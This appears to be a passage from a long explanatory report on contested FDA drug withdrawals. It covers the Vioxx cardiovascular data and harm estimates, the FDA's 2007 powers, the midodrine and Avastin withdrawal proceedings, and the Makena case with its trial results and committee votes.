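*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, against 26 on placebo. That is 1.5 events per 100 patients per year against 0.78, or about double the risk. Patients on Vioxx had 19 non-fatal heart attacks, and those on placebo had 6. Coronary deaths were again no higher on Vioxx, with 2 against 3 on placebo.

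The trial's outside safety board called Merck on the evening of September 23, 2004, and sent the data the next morning. Merck contacted the FDA on September 27, told officials of its decision at a meeting on the 28th, and announced the withdrawal on the 30th.

Gilmartin said that Merck could probably have kept Vioxx on the market with a new label, but that it withdrew the drug because patients had other treatments and the data raised questions about its safety. Merck also had to consider lawsuits, which would have been much harder to defend before a jury if it had kept selling Vioxx after such a result. Even after withdrawing the drug, Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims.

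Merck argued that the result was a surprise, because the two groups in APPROVe seemed to diverge only after 18 months of treatment. If that was right, shorter trials could not have revealed the danger. Graham and his co-authors on a large study of Vioxx users thought the trial more likely had too few events in its early months to show a difference. In VIGOR, heart attack rates had begun to separate after about one month. The journal that published APPROVe later printed a correction removing the claim about 18 months.

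### Estimating the number of people harmed

Graham had begun that study in 2001 with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital network in California, using some FDA money. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) followed about 1.4 million Kaiser patients who had filled prescriptions for NSAIDs between 1999 and 2001. They matched each of the 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with up to four other patients of the same age, sex and region, and compared which drugs the two groups had been taking.

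The study mainly compared Vioxx with celecoxib (Celebrex), Pfizer's rival COX-2 drug. Patients on high-dose Vioxx (more than 25 milligrams a day) had 3.58 times the odds of serious heart disease, with a confidence interval from 1.27 to 10.11. The interval is wide because only 10 of the heart patients and 8 of the matched controls were taking the high dose. At normal doses the odds were 1.47 times as high, which just missed statistical significance. Naproxen did not protect against serious heart disease.

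The study could not randomize patients, and its main records lacked reliable data on smoking and aspirin use. A telephone survey of 817 controls found that these habits differed little between users of different drugs, so they are less likely to explain the result.

The paper's national estimate of the harm came from a separate calculation, which did not use the Kaiser results. In outline, the formula was:

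excess cases = years of use × normal rate of heart attacks × (relative risk − 1)

Graham and his co-authors started with the 106.7 million American prescriptions for Vioxx, of which 17.6 percent were for the high dose. They assumed that the high dose multiplied the risk of a heart attack by five, as in VIGOR, and that the normal dose doubled it, as in APPROVe. For the usual rate of heart attacks, they used figures from two groups of NSAID users, 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 people per year. From these figures, they estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease over the drug's five years on the market.

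The range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it varies only the normal rate of heart attacks. The fivefold figure for the high dose comes from the comparison with naproxen and a small number of cases, yet the high dose accounts for about 46 percent of the estimated harm if prescriptions for both doses lasted equally long. The formula gives roughly 31,000 to 50,000 extra cases if it uses the Kaiser study's own results instead, with patients who had stopped taking NSAIDs as the comparison. An earlier version of the Kaiser report, which the FDA posted online in November 2004, had estimated nearly 28,000.

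The number of deaths is harder to estimate. Graham told the senators that 30 to 40 percent of the patients in the excess cases had probably died, and the published paper cited a national fatality rate of 44 percent. But neither VIGOR nor APPROVe showed a clear increase in coronary deaths, and the review of NSAID trials and observational studies concluded that the drugs mainly raised the risk of non-fatal heart attacks. The trials were too small to rule out extra deaths, but estimates of 30,000 or 50,000 deaths come from applying an ordinary fatality rate to heart attacks that may have been less deadly than usual.

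Gilmartin dismissed all such estimates as speculation, since heart attacks are common and many people on Vioxx would have had one anyway. That makes it hard to say which patients the drug injured, but researchers can still estimate the total. Even by the lower estimates, the harm was very large for a painkiller with many substitutes.

### The argument over responsibility

In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told the Senate committee that Vioxx was possibly the greatest drug safety catastrophe in history and blamed the FDA for much of it. In August 2004, six weeks before the withdrawal, he had prepared a conference poster concluding that nobody should prescribe or use high-dose Vioxx. He said his managers pressed him to change the conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the poster. The head of the Office of New Drugs said the FDA was "not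 contemplating" a warning against high-dose use. On September 22, the day before the safety board called Merck, a senior manager in Graham's own office described the study as "a scientific rumor."

He argued that CDER's structure made this kind of response predictable. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided what to do if they later proved dangerous, so acting on a safety problem could mean admitting a mistake. His own office could study the problem but had no power to act on it.

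Kweder gave a different account of the poster. She said FDA scientists had raised ordinary questions about the study's design and statistics, and had doubted that the data supported a complete ban on a dose whose label already advised against long-term use. She also said that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily and that Merck had acted responsibly throughout.

Both accounts can be partly true. Scientists often object to a colleague's draft for good reasons, and the high-dose result did rest on very few patients. But a manager's objection that a conclusion conflicts with the agency's current policy is not a scientific criticism. According to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, FDA managers also tried to discredit the researcher through anonymous calls to a group that protects whistleblowers.

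Graham's more important complaint was that CDER treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95 percent certainty that it was not. The agency uses a similar threshold to decide whether a drug works, which protects patients from useless products. Requiring the same certainty about harm makes it easier for a dangerous drug to stay on the market. It also fits poorly with the rule at withdrawal hearings, where the company bears the burden of proof.

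Merck answered that observational studies like Graham's often mislead. Gilmartin gave the example of hormone replacement therapy, which had seemed to protect women's hearts until randomized trials showed otherwise. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single observational study, but it is less persuasive as a defense of Merck's conduct, because the first serious warning about Vioxx had come from a randomized trial.

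The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to review its drug safety system. Graham told the senators to expect nothing meaningful from the review. But in September 2006 the Institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, supported much of his criticism of CDER's structure. It found that the safety staff had less authority and lower standing than the office that approves drugs, and that this imbalance had damaged relations between them. It recommended that the two offices share authority over decisions about the safety of approved drugs, and that a member of the safety staff join the review of each new drug.

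### The vote on whether Vioxx could return

In February 2005 the FDA asked a joint meeting of two of its advisory committees whether Vioxx should be allowed back on the market. They voted 17 to 15 in favor, although every member agreed that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Supporters had a reasonable case, because Vioxx was the only drug of its type with a proven benefit for the stomach, and some patients had found that nothing else relieved their pain.

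*The New York Times* soon reported that ten of the 32 voters had financial ties to companies that made these drugs, and that nine of the ten had supported Vioxx. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against its return. Merck never put the drug back on sale.

Even so, the vote shows how difficult a contested withdrawal would have been. Eight of the 22 experts without reported ties still thought doctors should be able to prescribe the drug, even though they had seen a placebo-controlled trial and Merck had already withdrawn it. In 2001 the FDA would have had only VIGOR to support its case.

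### The powers Congress added in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law on September 27, 2007, gave the FDA several options between negotiating with a company and trying to remove its drug.

If the FDA learns of a serious new risk, it can now order a change to the label. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. The two sides then normally have up to 30 days to discuss it, after which the FDA has 15 days to issue an order and the company has another 15 to comply. The process should take about three months, compared with 22 months for Vioxx.

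The FDA can also require a company to study a serious risk after approval. It must first show that reports of side effects and its own monitoring would not be enough, and it can demand a clinical trial only if a less burdensome study would not answer the question. Its third power is to restrict how a drug is used, for example by requiring special training for doctors or limiting which pharmacies may supply it. The Act requires consultation on these restrictions with the office responsible for safety after approval, but the Institute of Medicine had recommended giving that office shared authority. Companies that disobey face fines of up to $250,000 per violation, rising to $10 million if the violation continues.

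Congress also gave the FDA until July 2012 to build a system that could search the medical records of 100 million people for signs of harm. Graham had needed nearly three years to carry out one study of this kind.

With these powers, the FDA could have put the VIGOR results on the label in 2000, restricted the 50-milligram dose and ordered a trial designed to measure heart attacks. The trial would still have taken years, and millions of people would have kept taking the normal dose while it ran. The Act left the procedure for withdrawing an approval largely as it was. A company in Merck's position today could still contest a withdrawal and keep selling the drug in the meantime.

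## Midodrine and Avastin, 2010–2011: one kept, one withdrawn

The FDA adopted its lighter withdrawal procedure for accelerated approvals in 1992 but did not start a case under it until 2010. In August of that year it proposed to withdraw midodrine, a pill for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. In December it proposed to withdraw approval of the cancer drug Avastin for one use, breast cancer, and it did so eleven months later. Midodrine is still approved, although the FDA has never accepted its benefit as confirmed.

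### Midodrine: fourteen years without proof

People with orthostatic hypotension get dizzy or faint on standing because their blood pressure falls. Midodrine narrows the blood vessels, which raises the pressure for a few hours. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in September 1996 based on a surrogate endpoint, a rise in systolic pressure (the upper number) of at least 10 points one hour after a dose. Fewer than half of the patients in the trials responded, according to Relias Media's *Pharmacology Update*, but no other drug was approved for the condition.

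Patients want to stand and walk without fainting, and the evidence that midodrine helped them do this was thinner. The review *Pharmacological Interventions for Orthostatic Hypotension* describes a 1993 trial of 97 patients in which the highest dose raised standing blood pressure by 22 points, compared with 3 on placebo. Dizziness improved by 69 percent on that dose and 14 percent on placebo. These results were encouraging, but the FDA still required further studies to confirm the benefit.

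Shire, which by then owned the brand, ran studies that the FDA found inconclusive. Meanwhile the agency approved generic copies. A new trial would help every company selling midodrine, so each had a reason to let another pay for it. In March 2007 the FDA met with several generic makers and raised the possibility of three years of market exclusivity for any that completed the missing studies, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Comments Concerning Midodrine HCl Exclusivity Issues*. That August the agency asked the companies whether a firm could earn exclusivity if it paid less than half of a study's costs, and whether the FDA had the power to withdraw the approvals of companies that refused to cooperate (FDA, 2007).

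Nobody ran the trials, and the FDA threatened to withdraw midodrine in August 2008 and again a year later. The second threat required half the patients to be enrolled by April 12, 2010, all of them by June 12, and full reports by October 12. In September 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FDA's monitoring of these studies. It used midodrine as its example, which had gone longer without the promised evidence than any other drug given accelerated approval.

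The threat of withdrawal gave Shire little reason to comply, because the company already planned to stop selling its version of midodrine. It told the FDA in November 2009 that sales would end on September 30, 2010, according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update* (2010).

### The proposal and the retreat

On August 16, 2010, the FDA proposed to withdraw every version of midodrine because the required studies had not been carried out with due diligence. It did not claim that the drug was dangerous or useless. The lawyer Karst (2010) explained in *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals* that the generic makers could send comments but not take part in a hearing as full parties. After withdrawal, doctors could use midodrine only under the rules for experimental drugs, though the FDA would look into special access for patients.

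About 100,000 Americans had been prescribed midodrine the year before, and many of them protested, as did their doctors. The Heart Rhythm Society, which represents heart specialists, wrote on August 24 that the FDA had identified no problem with the drug's safety or effectiveness, according to Cardiovascular Business' *HRS, FDA express views over proposed midodrine withdrawal*. On September 8, the American Society of Nephrology wrote to the FDA asking it to consider dialysis patients, whose blood pressure can fall during treatment (ASN 2010). Midodrine was not approved for that use, but kidney doctors relied on it when other measures failed.

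Several medical societies, with about 60,000 members between them, also wrote a joint letter, which ASN published. They conceded that clinical data were not available and appealed instead to their members' "collective experience and expertise." The letter helped stop the case before any hearing took place, although under the Supreme Court's *Hynson* ruling, that kind of evidence would not entitle a company to a hearing in an ordinary effectiveness case.

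The FDA backed down on September 3, eighteen days after its proposal, according to the advocacy group ACSH's *Dispatch* (2010). *FDA Relents from Midodrine Recall* (2010) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that patients would keep access "while the necessary data is collected and the legal issues get sorted out." Ten days later the agency explained that its proposal had only been a "step in the regulatory process." This was legally correct, but the FDA did not take the next step. It received a request for a hearing and had still not scheduled one in November 2011. In the meantime it opened a public docket to discuss how companies might conduct the trials.

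### What the later trials settled

Shire eventually agreed to run two more trials. Both recruited people who were already taking midodrine and tested whether they got worse without it.

The larger trial, which ended in November 2013, randomly assigned 67 patients to a single dose of midodrine or placebo. The investigators counted a patient as failing if both dizziness rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale and fainting or near-fainting got worse. EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Phase 4, Randomized-withdrawal, Double-blind, Placebo controlled, Parallel-group Study* (2015) gives failure rates of 30.3 percent on midodrine (10 patients) and 44.1 percent on placebo (15 patients), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 38 percentage points in midodrine's favor to 10 points against it, so the result was consistent with either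 a large benefit or none.

In the other trial, which had a better result, nineteen patients took midodrine on one day and placebo on another, in random order. An hour after each dose, they lay on a table that tilted them upright. They lasted an average of 27 minutes on midodrine before they nearly fainted, and 18 minutes on placebo (p = 0.013). The group was very small, and the patients were selected because they had clearly worsened when they stopped the drug. The trial is good evidence that midodrine works for some people for a few hours, but it provides little evidence of how many other users benefit.

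In October 2019 the FDA ruled that Shire had not withdrawn its brand of midodrine for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The ruling let the agency approve new generic copies, even though it wrote in the notice, Federal Register's *Determination That PROAMATINE (Midodrine Hydrochloride) Tablets* (2019), that the drug's benefit "remains subject to verification." In May 2026, almost thirty years after its approval, midodrine was still on *Ongoing*, the FDA's list of accelerated approvals that have not become full ones. Droxidopa, the only other drug on the list for low blood pressure on standing, has been there since 2014. The maker of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, later cited midodrine as a precedent for staying on sale.

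### Avastin: a strong first result and two weaker ones

Avastin (bevacizumab) is an antibody that blocks a protein tumors use to grow blood vessels. Genentech, part of the Swiss company Roche, first won approval for it in 2004, for colorectal cancer. In February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body), in combination with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. The approval covered patients with HER2-negative tumors who had not yet had chemotherapy for metastatic disease. Their cancer was essentially incurable, and patients with metastatic breast cancer typically lived 18 to 24 months.

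The approval rested mainly on one trial, E2100, which compared paclitaxel plus Avastin with paclitaxel alone. Avastin lengthened median progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, by 5.5 months. But patients on Avastin did not live significantly longer, and an earlier trial in patients with more heavily treated breast cancer had found no significant benefit on either measure. In December 2007 the FDA's cancer advisory committee voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency approved the use anyway because the delay in tumor growth was so large, on condition that Genentech confirm that delay.

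Genentech offered two trials that were already under way, AVADO and RIBBON1. It submitted the results in November 2009, less than two years after the approval. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, compared them with E2100 in a memo: Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, gave these figures:

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Hazard ratio for tumor growth or death | Gain in median time without tumor growth | Significant gain in survival |
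|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months | No |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months | No |
| RIBBON1 | Taxane- or anthracycline-based | 0.64 | 1.2 months | No |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months | No |

A hazard ratio of 0.48 means that, at any given time, patients on Avastin were progressing or dying at 48 percent of the rate of the other group. By this measure the confirmatory trials had weaker results than E2100, but all of them were statistically significant. The medians look much worse, partly because a median compares the two groups at only one point, when half the patients in each have progressed. The confirmatory trials did find an effect on a surrogate, though a smaller one, and still no evidence that women lived longer.

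The trials did not show that women felt better either. The investigators had not collected data on symptoms caused by tumor growth, and most of the women had few or no symptoms when they joined. Avastin raised the rate of serious side effects, including bleeding, heart attacks, strokes and holes in the gut. Pazdur's office attributed the deaths of 0.8 to 1.2 percent of patients in the breast cancer trials to the drug.

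Pazdur also had a plausible explanation for the gap between the trials. The investigators had stopped E2100 early, after 357 of 546 planned events, while AVADO and RIBBON1 ran nearly to completion. A trial that stops early because the results look good is more likely to overstate a drug's benefit by chance, and he thought the 5.5 months might be a "random high."

### Genentech asks for another trial

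On July 20, 2010, the advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to recommend removing the breast cancer indication. CDER proposed the withdrawal in December, and Genentech requested a hearing, which took place on June 28 and 29, 2011.

Genentech wanted to keep the approval while it designed and ran another trial. Its main scientific argument was that Avastin might work better with paclitaxel than with the other chemotherapy drugs. The FDA had approved Avastin only with paclitaxel, the combination tested in the E2100 trial. Weak results with docetaxel or capecitabine did not prove that E2100 was wrong.

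That was a fair point about the trials, but Pazdur noted that Genentech itself had proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 as the confirmatory trials in 2008, expecting Avastin to have a similar effect with any chemotherapy. No clinical or laboratory evidence had since shown a special interaction with paclitaxel. Another trial might have found one, but in the meantime women would have taken a drug with known and sometimes fatal side effects, based on a theory that appeared to fit the results after the fact.

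Patients and their families sent the FDA many accounts of how Avastin had helped. Pazdur accepted that some women might have benefited. But they were taking Avastin along with chemotherapy, so neither they nor their doctors could tell which drug had helped. The FDA also had no way to identify in advance the women who would benefit, if such a group existed. And patients who had died or done badly on Avastin were presumably less likely to write in. These problems don't make the accounts insincere, but they are why a controlled trial was needed to tell whether Avastin worked.

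The committee voted unanimously against Genentech on every question, concluding that the trials had not verified a benefit, that the evidence did not show Avastin was safe or effective for this use, and that the FDA should not continue the approval during further studies if the agency found grounds for withdrawal (Karst, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, 2011).

Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed in a 69-page decision on November 18, 2011. She found that the new trials had "substantially changed the profile" of Avastin and that the available data no longer supported its approval for breast cancer. She considered narrowing the approved use instead, but Genentech had not identified a group of women for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. She called the decision difficult and encouraged the company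 to look for such a group in new studies. She said patients still had to be confident that their drugs were "both safe and effective for their intended use," according to Medical Xpress' *US revokes Roche's Avastin for breast cancer* (2011).

The FDA has good reason to refuse a company a second chance while its drug stays on sale, because a company that can answer a disappointing confirmatory trial by promising another could keep its approval indefinitely. According to Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, the FDA relied on the Avastin case in 2024 when it refused a similar request for another cancer drug, saying the request was contrary to what Congress had intended. But the FDA had allowed midodrine this kind of extension only fourteen months before Hamburg's decision on Avastin.

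### What Avastin's users kept

Genentech did not appeal. It had less to lose than a company facing the withdrawal of all of a drug's approvals, because Avastin remained approved in the United States for certain cancers of the colon, lung, kidney and brain. Roche said in *FDA Commissioner Announces Final Decision on Avastin for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2011) that the decision did not affect approvals in other countries.

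American doctors could also go on prescribing Avastin for breast cancer after Hamburg's decision, though Genentech could no longer market it for that use. The FDA decides which uses a company may put on a drug's label and promote, but it does not generally stop doctors from prescribing an approved drug for something else (off-label use). Patients could still get Avastin if their doctor prescribed it and the cost was covered.

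Whether insurers paid for Avastin depended partly on bodies outside the FDA. *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* (2011) noted that in July 2011, after the hearing, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centers, had reaffirmed its support for using the drug in breast cancer. Insurers often follow the network's guidelines. Medicare generally has to cover an off-label cancer treatment if a reference work it recognizes supports the use, and the network publishes one of these works. Some insurers therefore kept paying, and for a patient who needs an expensive drug, the insurer's decision can matter more than the FDA's.

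### Why the outcomes differed

Patients defended both drugs, so midodrine's survival had more to do with who joined them. Medical societies supported midodrine, while the FDA's own cancer experts voted 12 to 1 and then unanimously against Avastin, even though the cancer centers' network disagreed. Patients' experience with midodrine was also more persuasive, because someone who faints without a pill and can stand an hour after taking it has at least a rough test of whether it works. Nobody can test in this way whether Avastin has delayed a tumor's growth.

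The quality of the evidence probably mattered more. The FDA had two large, completed trials of Avastin and a count of deaths, while its case against midodrine in 2010 rested on the maker's missed deadlines. Both are grounds for withdrawal, but patients and doctors find failed trials more convincing. The Heart Rhythm Society could reasonably object that patients would lose midodrine because its maker had not met its obligations. In another case that fits this pattern, Pfizer withdrew its leukemia drug Mylotarg in 2010 at the FDA's request after a required trial found no benefit.

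But a disappointing trial did not always lead to withdrawal. When the lung cancer drug Iressa failed its confirmatory trial some years earlier, the FDA restricted it to patients who were benefiting or had benefited from it, as FDA Law Blog's *Is FDA Poised to Withdraw the First Subpart H Approval?* described. The FDA also kept midodrine on the market after its larger trial missed its goal in 2013. The small positive trial may have helped, but by then the agency had also seen the reaction when it tried to remove the drug.

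The proof for midodrine was missing mainly because of the generic makers. The duty to run the trials fell on a company that was leaving the market, while five others sold copies. Avastin had a single maker, which had the duty to run the trials, the money to do so and a profitable indication to protect. Midodrine's generic makers also made withdrawal harder to justify, since it would have ended the sales of companies that had never been responsible for the original studies.

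Patients on midodrine would also have lost more. In 2010 no other drug was approved for their condition, so doctors had to prescribe any alternative off-label. Women who stopped Avastin could continue the chemotherapy they were taking with it, and their doctors could still prescribe Avastin itself. Midodrine had only one approved use, so withdrawing it would have taken the drug away from everyone, including dialysis patients who took it off-label. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of this difference from that of the difference in evidence. But it helps explain why the FDA went through with its proposal on Avastin and not the one on midodrine, since withdrawal was its only formal penalty for the missing midodrine trials and would have hurt mostly patients.

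## Makena, 2011–2023: withdrawal after a failed trial

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. Eight years later, a much larger trial found no sign that it worked. In October 2020 CDER proposed to withdraw the approval under the procedure it had used for midodrine and Avastin. The company contested the proposal, and the FDA withdrew the approval 913 days after the proposal was made. Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug it had approved on promising early data off the market. Avastin had lost only one of its approved uses and stayed on the market for the others, but Makena had no other approved use.

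Makena is a synthetic version of progesterone, a hormone that helps the uterus sustain a pregnancy. The FDA approved it for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a spontaneous preterm birth, which is a birth before 37 weeks that doctors did not induce. They received weekly injections, starting between weeks 16 and 20 and ending at week 37 or delivery. The FDA had approved no other drug for this purpose.

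### The Meis trial and the 2011 approval

The approval relied on a single study, known as the Meis trial after its lead author. Researchers at 19 American university centers ran it from 1999 to 2002 and randomly assigned 463 women to the drug or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. The main result, according to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), was that 37 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo.

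The trial stopped early because the benefit seemed clear, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*, so it may have overstated the effect, as Pazdur suspected of E2100, the main Avastin trial. The women on placebo had also done unexpectedly badly. The researchers had assumed that 37 percent of untreated women would deliver early, and the women on Makena did no better than that. CDER and its outside advisers both asked whether the high rate on placebo had made the drug look effective.

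Another problem for the application was the outcome the trial had measured. Parents and doctors want to prevent premature birth mainly because it can kill or disable the baby. The Meis trial was not designed to test whether the drug prevented those harms, and its data on newborns were inconclusive. Among live births, 11.9 percent of babies in the drug group died or had a serious complication, compared with 17.2 percent in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer newborns died in the drug group, but it had more miscarriages and stillbirths, so total death rates were similar, at 6.2 percent with the drug and 7.2 percent with placebo.

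CDER therefore had to decide whether a later birth was good evidence of a healthier baby. Babies born later are generally more developed and do better. An extra week matters a great deal at 27 weeks, but its benefit at 36 weeks was less clear. Doctors also know little about what causes early labor. If labor sometimes starts because something in the uterus is harming the baby, a drug that delays birth could increase the harm.

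In 2006 an FDA advisory committee voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for preventing illness and death in newborns. It accepted 35 weeks by 13 to 8 and 32 weeks by 20 to 1. This was a problem for the company because the Meis trial's strongest result was at 37 weeks. The results at 35 and 32 weeks also favored the drug, but CDER did not think they were strong enough to support approval based on a single trial.

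The application failed in its first two rounds of review. By the time the company resubmitted it in 2010, newer research had shown that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks had more problems than full-term babies. CDER now accepted a reduction in births before 37 weeks as an intermediate endpoint, reasonably likely to predict a benefit to newborns. It gave Makena accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, on condition that the company complete a second trial to show whether newborns did better.

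### Nine years to a negative result

That second trial, PROLONG, had started in November 2009. The company opened it in the United States and Canada before the approval because it expected recruitment there to become much harder once women could get Makena by prescription. As it expected, few American women with a history of preterm birth wanted to risk receiving a placebo when their doctor could prescribe the drug, so the company turned to other countries. Of the 1,708 women who took part, 36 percent were in Russia, 25 percent in Ukraine and 23 percent in the United States. Most of the Americans had joined before the approval.

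The approval thus slowed the trial meant to test it. The last patient visit took place in October 2018, almost nine years after the trial began (Brennan 2019, *Makena Withdrawal*). The FDA had expected the company to finish its two required studies in 2016 and 2018, but later extended both deadlines by two years. AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which bought Makena for $675 million in 2014, sold $973 million of it between 2015 and 2017, while PROLONG was still running.

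The company needed a good result on both of PROLONG's main endpoints, which were birth before 35 weeks and a composite index for newborns. The index counted any baby who died or had at least one of five serious conditions, including severe breathing problems, bleeding in the brain and proven infection. The Meis researchers did not choose this index in advance; the company calculated it later for the Meis trial at CDER's request. The FDA's figures for both trials are below.

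| Outcome | Meis: drug | Meis: placebo | PROLONG: drug | PROLONG: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn death or serious illness | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Makena missed both endpoints in PROLONG. The trial also found no effect on births before 37 weeks, the outcome on which the FDA had based its approval. The Meis trial had estimated that the drug cut this risk by 32 percent, with a confidence interval from 16 to 46 percent. In PROLONG the interval ran from a 12 percent reduction to a 28 percent increase, so the two ranges do not overlap. PROLONG was less decisive about births before 35 weeks, where it could not rule out a reduction of up to 29 percent. The trial removed most of the reason for thinking that Makena worked, though it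 did not prove that the drug was useless.

### The first committee splits

AMAG announced the results in March 2019, and the FDA took them to its advisory committee on October 29. All 16 members agreed that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to newborns. They also voted 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that Makena reduced the risk of another preterm birth.

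They were much less sure what the FDA should do about it. Nine voted to recommend withdrawal, and seven voted to leave Makena on sale and require a new trial. So at least four members must have wanted to keep a drug they did not think the evidence supported. AMAG pointed out that five of the six members who practiced obstetrics had voted to keep it. Without Makena, these doctors would have to tell patients with a history of preterm birth that they had nothing to offer them.

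CDER proposed withdrawal more than eleven months after the vote. It gave two grounds, either of which was enough: the confirmatory trial had failed to verify the benefit, and the drug was no longer shown to be effective.

### Where the 913 days went

The Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) gives the dates of each step, from which the length of each stage follows:

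| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to the company's request for a hearing | October 5 to October 14, 2020 | 9 |
| Request to the FDA's grant of a hearing | October 14, 2020 to August 18, 2021 | 308 |
| Grant to the start of the hearing | August 18, 2021 to October 17, 2022 | 425 |
| Start of the hearing to withdrawal | October 17, 2022 to April 6, 2023 | 171 |

AMAG requested a hearing well before the 15-day deadline. It also asked for 30 more days to submit its evidence, got an extension, and filed the evidence on December 4, 2020. The FDA then took another 257 days to grant the hearing. That delay is hard to justify, because the old rule did not require the agency to screen requests.

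The process was difficult partly because Janet Woodcock, the acting FDA Commissioner, had taken part in CDER's earlier work on Makena and recused herself. She delegated her role to the agency's chief scientist, Denise Hinton, who granted the hearing in August 2021. While the hearing request was pending, Covis Pharma acquired AMAG, which owned Makena, and took over the case.

Hinton chose Celia Witten, a senior official at the FDA center that regulates vaccines and other biological products, to preside. Witten described the next fourteen months as "extensive pre-hearing preparations and exchanges." She had to settle disputes between CDER and Covis over document requests, decide what the two sides would file before the hearing, and write the questions for the committee. She also had to assemble the committee. She asked both sides what expertise it should have, and the FDA asked professional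 societies to nominate temporary members. Nine of the sixteen final members were temporary. The FDA did not publish the notice of the hearing until August 17, 2022, a year after granting the hearing.

The hearing took three days. Witten delivered her report three months later, on January 19, 2023, and recommended withdrawal. The two sides had until March 6 to respond, and the decision came a month later.

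The extension for Covis's predecessor was a small part of the delay, and Covis shared responsibility for the disputes over documents. But the rule set no deadline for the FDA in the two longest stages, which together lasted two years.

### The questions in 2022

Witten put three questions to a vote on October 19, 2022. The committee had fifteen voting members.

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
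|---|---|---|---|
| Do PROLONG's findings verify Makena's benefit to newborns? | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Does the available evidence show that Makena reduces the risk of preterm birth in the women it was approved for? | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Should the FDA let Makena stay on the market while the company designs and runs a suitable confirmatory trial? | 1 | 14 | 0 |

Covis had already conceded the first point in a letter to the FDA in July 2022, three months before the hearing began, and so accepted that the agency had legal grounds for withdrawal. The company could still argue against withdrawal because, under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw an accelerated approval on these grounds but is not required to. Witten asked the third question for that reason.

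The member who abstained on the second question said the trials had shown neither that Makena worked nor that it didn't. Others agreed with her about the evidence but voted no, because the question was whether anyone had shown that the drug worked. One of them said the two trials had put doctors back where they were before anyone had studied the drug.

The change from 9–7 in 2019 to 14–1 is striking, especially among obstetricians. The new committee included ten of them, and at most one voted to keep the drug. Anjali Kaimal, an obstetrics professor who had herself had a preterm birth, said she had "struggled with this mightily," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug meant to prevent premature births should be removed from market* (2022), but she voted for removal because she did not think it right to give vulnerable patients an ineffective treatment. The membership had changed since 2019,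 so we cannot tell from the votes how many people changed their minds. The later committee had also seen more studies and heard a much fuller argument from CDER.

### What Covis argued

Covis's first scientific argument was that the women in PROLONG were at lower risk of preterm birth than the women in the Meis trial, so the drug had less to prevent. In the Meis trial 59 percent of the women were Black, compared with 7 percent in PROLONG, and the groups also differed in education, marital status, substance use and history of earlier births. Covis doubted that doctors in Russia and Ukraine had accurately recorded how early the women's previous babies were born. It also noted that only 2 percent of the women in PROLONG had a short cervix, which makes an early birth more likely. According to BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis’ Makena from the Market*, the company concluded that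 PROLONG "does not and cannot invalidate" the Meis trial's result.

CDER agreed that the populations differed but replied that this could explain the results only if Makena worked better in women at higher risk. A difficult history can raise a woman's chance of an early birth without changing how she responds to the drug. CDER looked for differences in response in both trials. In the Meis trial, the drug seemed to help Black women and other women about equally. In PROLONG, it seemed to help neither group, and it did no better among American women than among the rest. The birth weights of the Russian and Ukrainian women's earlier babies gave no sign that doctors had recorded the babies' gestational ages wrongly. The Meis researchers had not recorded how many women had a short cervix, so nobody could compare the trials on that point.

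Covis also said that PROLONG was too small, because so few women on placebo gave birth early. A trial with too few events can easily miss a real benefit. But, as one committee member pointed out, its results would then usually favor the drug without reaching statistical significance. In PROLONG, the differences at 35 and 32 weeks each favored the drug by less than one percentage point, and the difference at 37 weeks favored placebo.

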